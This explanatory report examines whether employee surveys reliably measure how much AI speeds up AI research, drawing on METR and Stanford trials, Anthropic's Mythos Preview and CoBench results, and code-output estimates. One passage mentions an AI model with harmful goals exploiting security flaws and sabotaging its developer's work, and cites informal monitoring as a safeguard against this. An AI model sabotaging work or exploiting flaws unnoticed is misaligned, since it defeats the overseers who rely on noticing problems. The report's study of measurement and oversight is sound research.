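If employees overstate how much AI speeds up their work, a company that trusts them will act too early. It might spend money on safeguards before it needs them, but it would not overlook a dangerous acceleration. For example, if staff reported a fourfold gain when the true gain was twofold, the company would calculate from Redwood's formula that AI progress was 1.76 times as fast as without AI, when the true figure was 1.31.

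Some evidence suggests that people at AI companies overstate what models contribute. In their first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff claimed several times that it had independently made a major research contribution. The company investigated and found that each contribution was real, but smaller than it had seemed or of a different kind. Some apparent discoveries were a person's ideas that the model had reliably carried out. But Anthropic checked only claims of success, so it would not have noticed contributions that people had underestimated.

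Exaggerated answers make a company more cautious only if it believes them. Managers who expect staff to exaggerate can dismiss a high figure even when it is accurate, and can use METR's first trial to justify doing so. But that trial doesn't show how much they should discount the figure.

Its developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, which would make them 1.25 times as fast. They actually worked at 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff by 1.5 gives 2.7. In the Copilot web server trial, however, users estimated that they had saved 35% of their time, but the measured saving was 56%. Correcting for this underestimate raises the fourfold figure to 5.9, which is above the 5.3 that Redwood calculates for a doubling of AI progress.

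Neither correction is credible, because METR's trial had only 16 developers and the underestimate in the web server trial could easily be due to chance. But the two corrections show that a company can't assume surveys overstate AI's effect. METR knows of only one field study, its own, that compared people's estimates of AI's effect with the measured effect on the same group.

Overrating the security of one's own code is more dangerous than underrating it. In the Stanford trial, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet rated it as more secure. A company that relied on such ratings would check too little and miss flaws that an attacker, or an AI system with harmful goals, could exploit. Anthropic lists informal monitoring during ordinary internal use among its safeguards against sabotage by its own models. This monitoring works only if employees notice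 problems in the model's work.

To judge whether a model could replace a junior researcher, employees have to predict what it could do after months of improvements, rather than assess how long their own work took or how good it was. No trial has measured how accurate people are at this. The machine-learning experts in METR's first trial expected too much of AI, which suggests that employees might as well. But the framing and follow-ups in the Opus 4.6 survey could have pushed employees to underestimate the model, which is the more dangerous error here. Anthropic could check such forecasts by waiting three months and testing whether the improved model can do a junior researcher's job.

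### Why companies ask anyway, and how they could ask better

METR still considers surveys useful. They are cheap and quick, and a company can use them to study its unreleased models. Randomized trials are expensive, and they require developers to do some work without AI, which many now refuse to do. Researchers can also use surveys to learn things that are hard to measure in other ways, such as which tasks people still refuse to give to AI.

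METR and Redwood suggest several improvements:

- Ask about the value of people's work as well as its speed, and publish the exact question.
- Let respondents give any probability, or at least include an option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)".
- Use neutral wording, survey more people, and report how long they had used the model.
- Ask managers or productivity researchers about their colleagues' gains, since they may judge these more objectively than the people doing the work.
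- Have an outside organization run the survey, ideally with the same questions at several companies.

METR wants estimates from larger samples of staff, while Redwood would rather hear from employees who have thought carefully about the different meanings of productivity, even if they are not representative. Redwood's approach would reduce confusion about the question. But people with a strong interest in AI forecasting may also have strong expectations. If their estimates reflect general opinions about AI more than recent work, choosing respondents for their interest could make the bias worse.

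METR also suggests giving survey answers real consequences. In its survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR regards this as weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the benefit of faster work. In a future survey, METR might actually take AI away from some respondents for a month, to give people a reason to think about how much they would lose.

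### From opinions to work records

Code output can be measured without asking people how productive they feel. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) estimates what this implies for research, in a note that gives a personal opinion and that others at METR disagree with. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, a simple economic model gives a gain of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times.

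The eightfold increase probably overstates the useful code. In METR's first trial, ten developers who completed tasks in both conditions wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 2.6. Correcting for this would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4 times, and Kwa's estimate of the research gain to about 2 times. Researchers may also build things they hardly need. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that displays how all of a project's tasks depend on one another. Allowing for such problems, Kwa puts the gain from coding agents at about 2.5 times, between Redwood's guess and the figure from Anthropic's staff.

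People's misjudgments can still distort the results of this method. In the model, Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly between coding and other work. If they overestimate how much AI helps, or enjoy using it, they may write code when they would achieve more by thinking or running experiments, and the line count will still rise.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, combined several kinds of evidence. The company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to a news item on Webull, and rated the risk from automated research as low. It was less confident in this rating than before because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between models, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

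One of Anthropic's newer tests, CoBench, uses problems that its staff had already solved and measures how often a model can find the underlying cause. According to thezvi's newsletter commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic considers 85% the level at which a model could fully substitute for its research staff. CoBench replaces opinions about a model with results on real work, but the 85% threshold is still a judgment. Diagnosing a known problem also differs from deciding which problem to work on. Substantial numbers of Anthropic's engineers had also come to think that AI could replace junior employees within several months.

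Anthropic also tracks an index that combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. Anthropic reasons that if the index rises no faster than before, AI is probably not accelerating progress. With Mythos Preview, the index rose faster by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the researchers divided the trend. Anthropic attributed the faster rise to human research. It relied on self-reports from interviews with the people responsible, who said that AI had not helped them significantly.

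Google DeepMind put more weight on records of its work and on a capability index. Google's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, found that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research as a whole and that people remained involved even though AI was automating some parts.

Work records can show that people are still involved, but not how long the work would have taken without AI. A developer who spends five minutes steering an agent instead of a day writing code still counts as involved. An index can also rise at a steady rate while AI contributes a lot, if progress is becoming harder.
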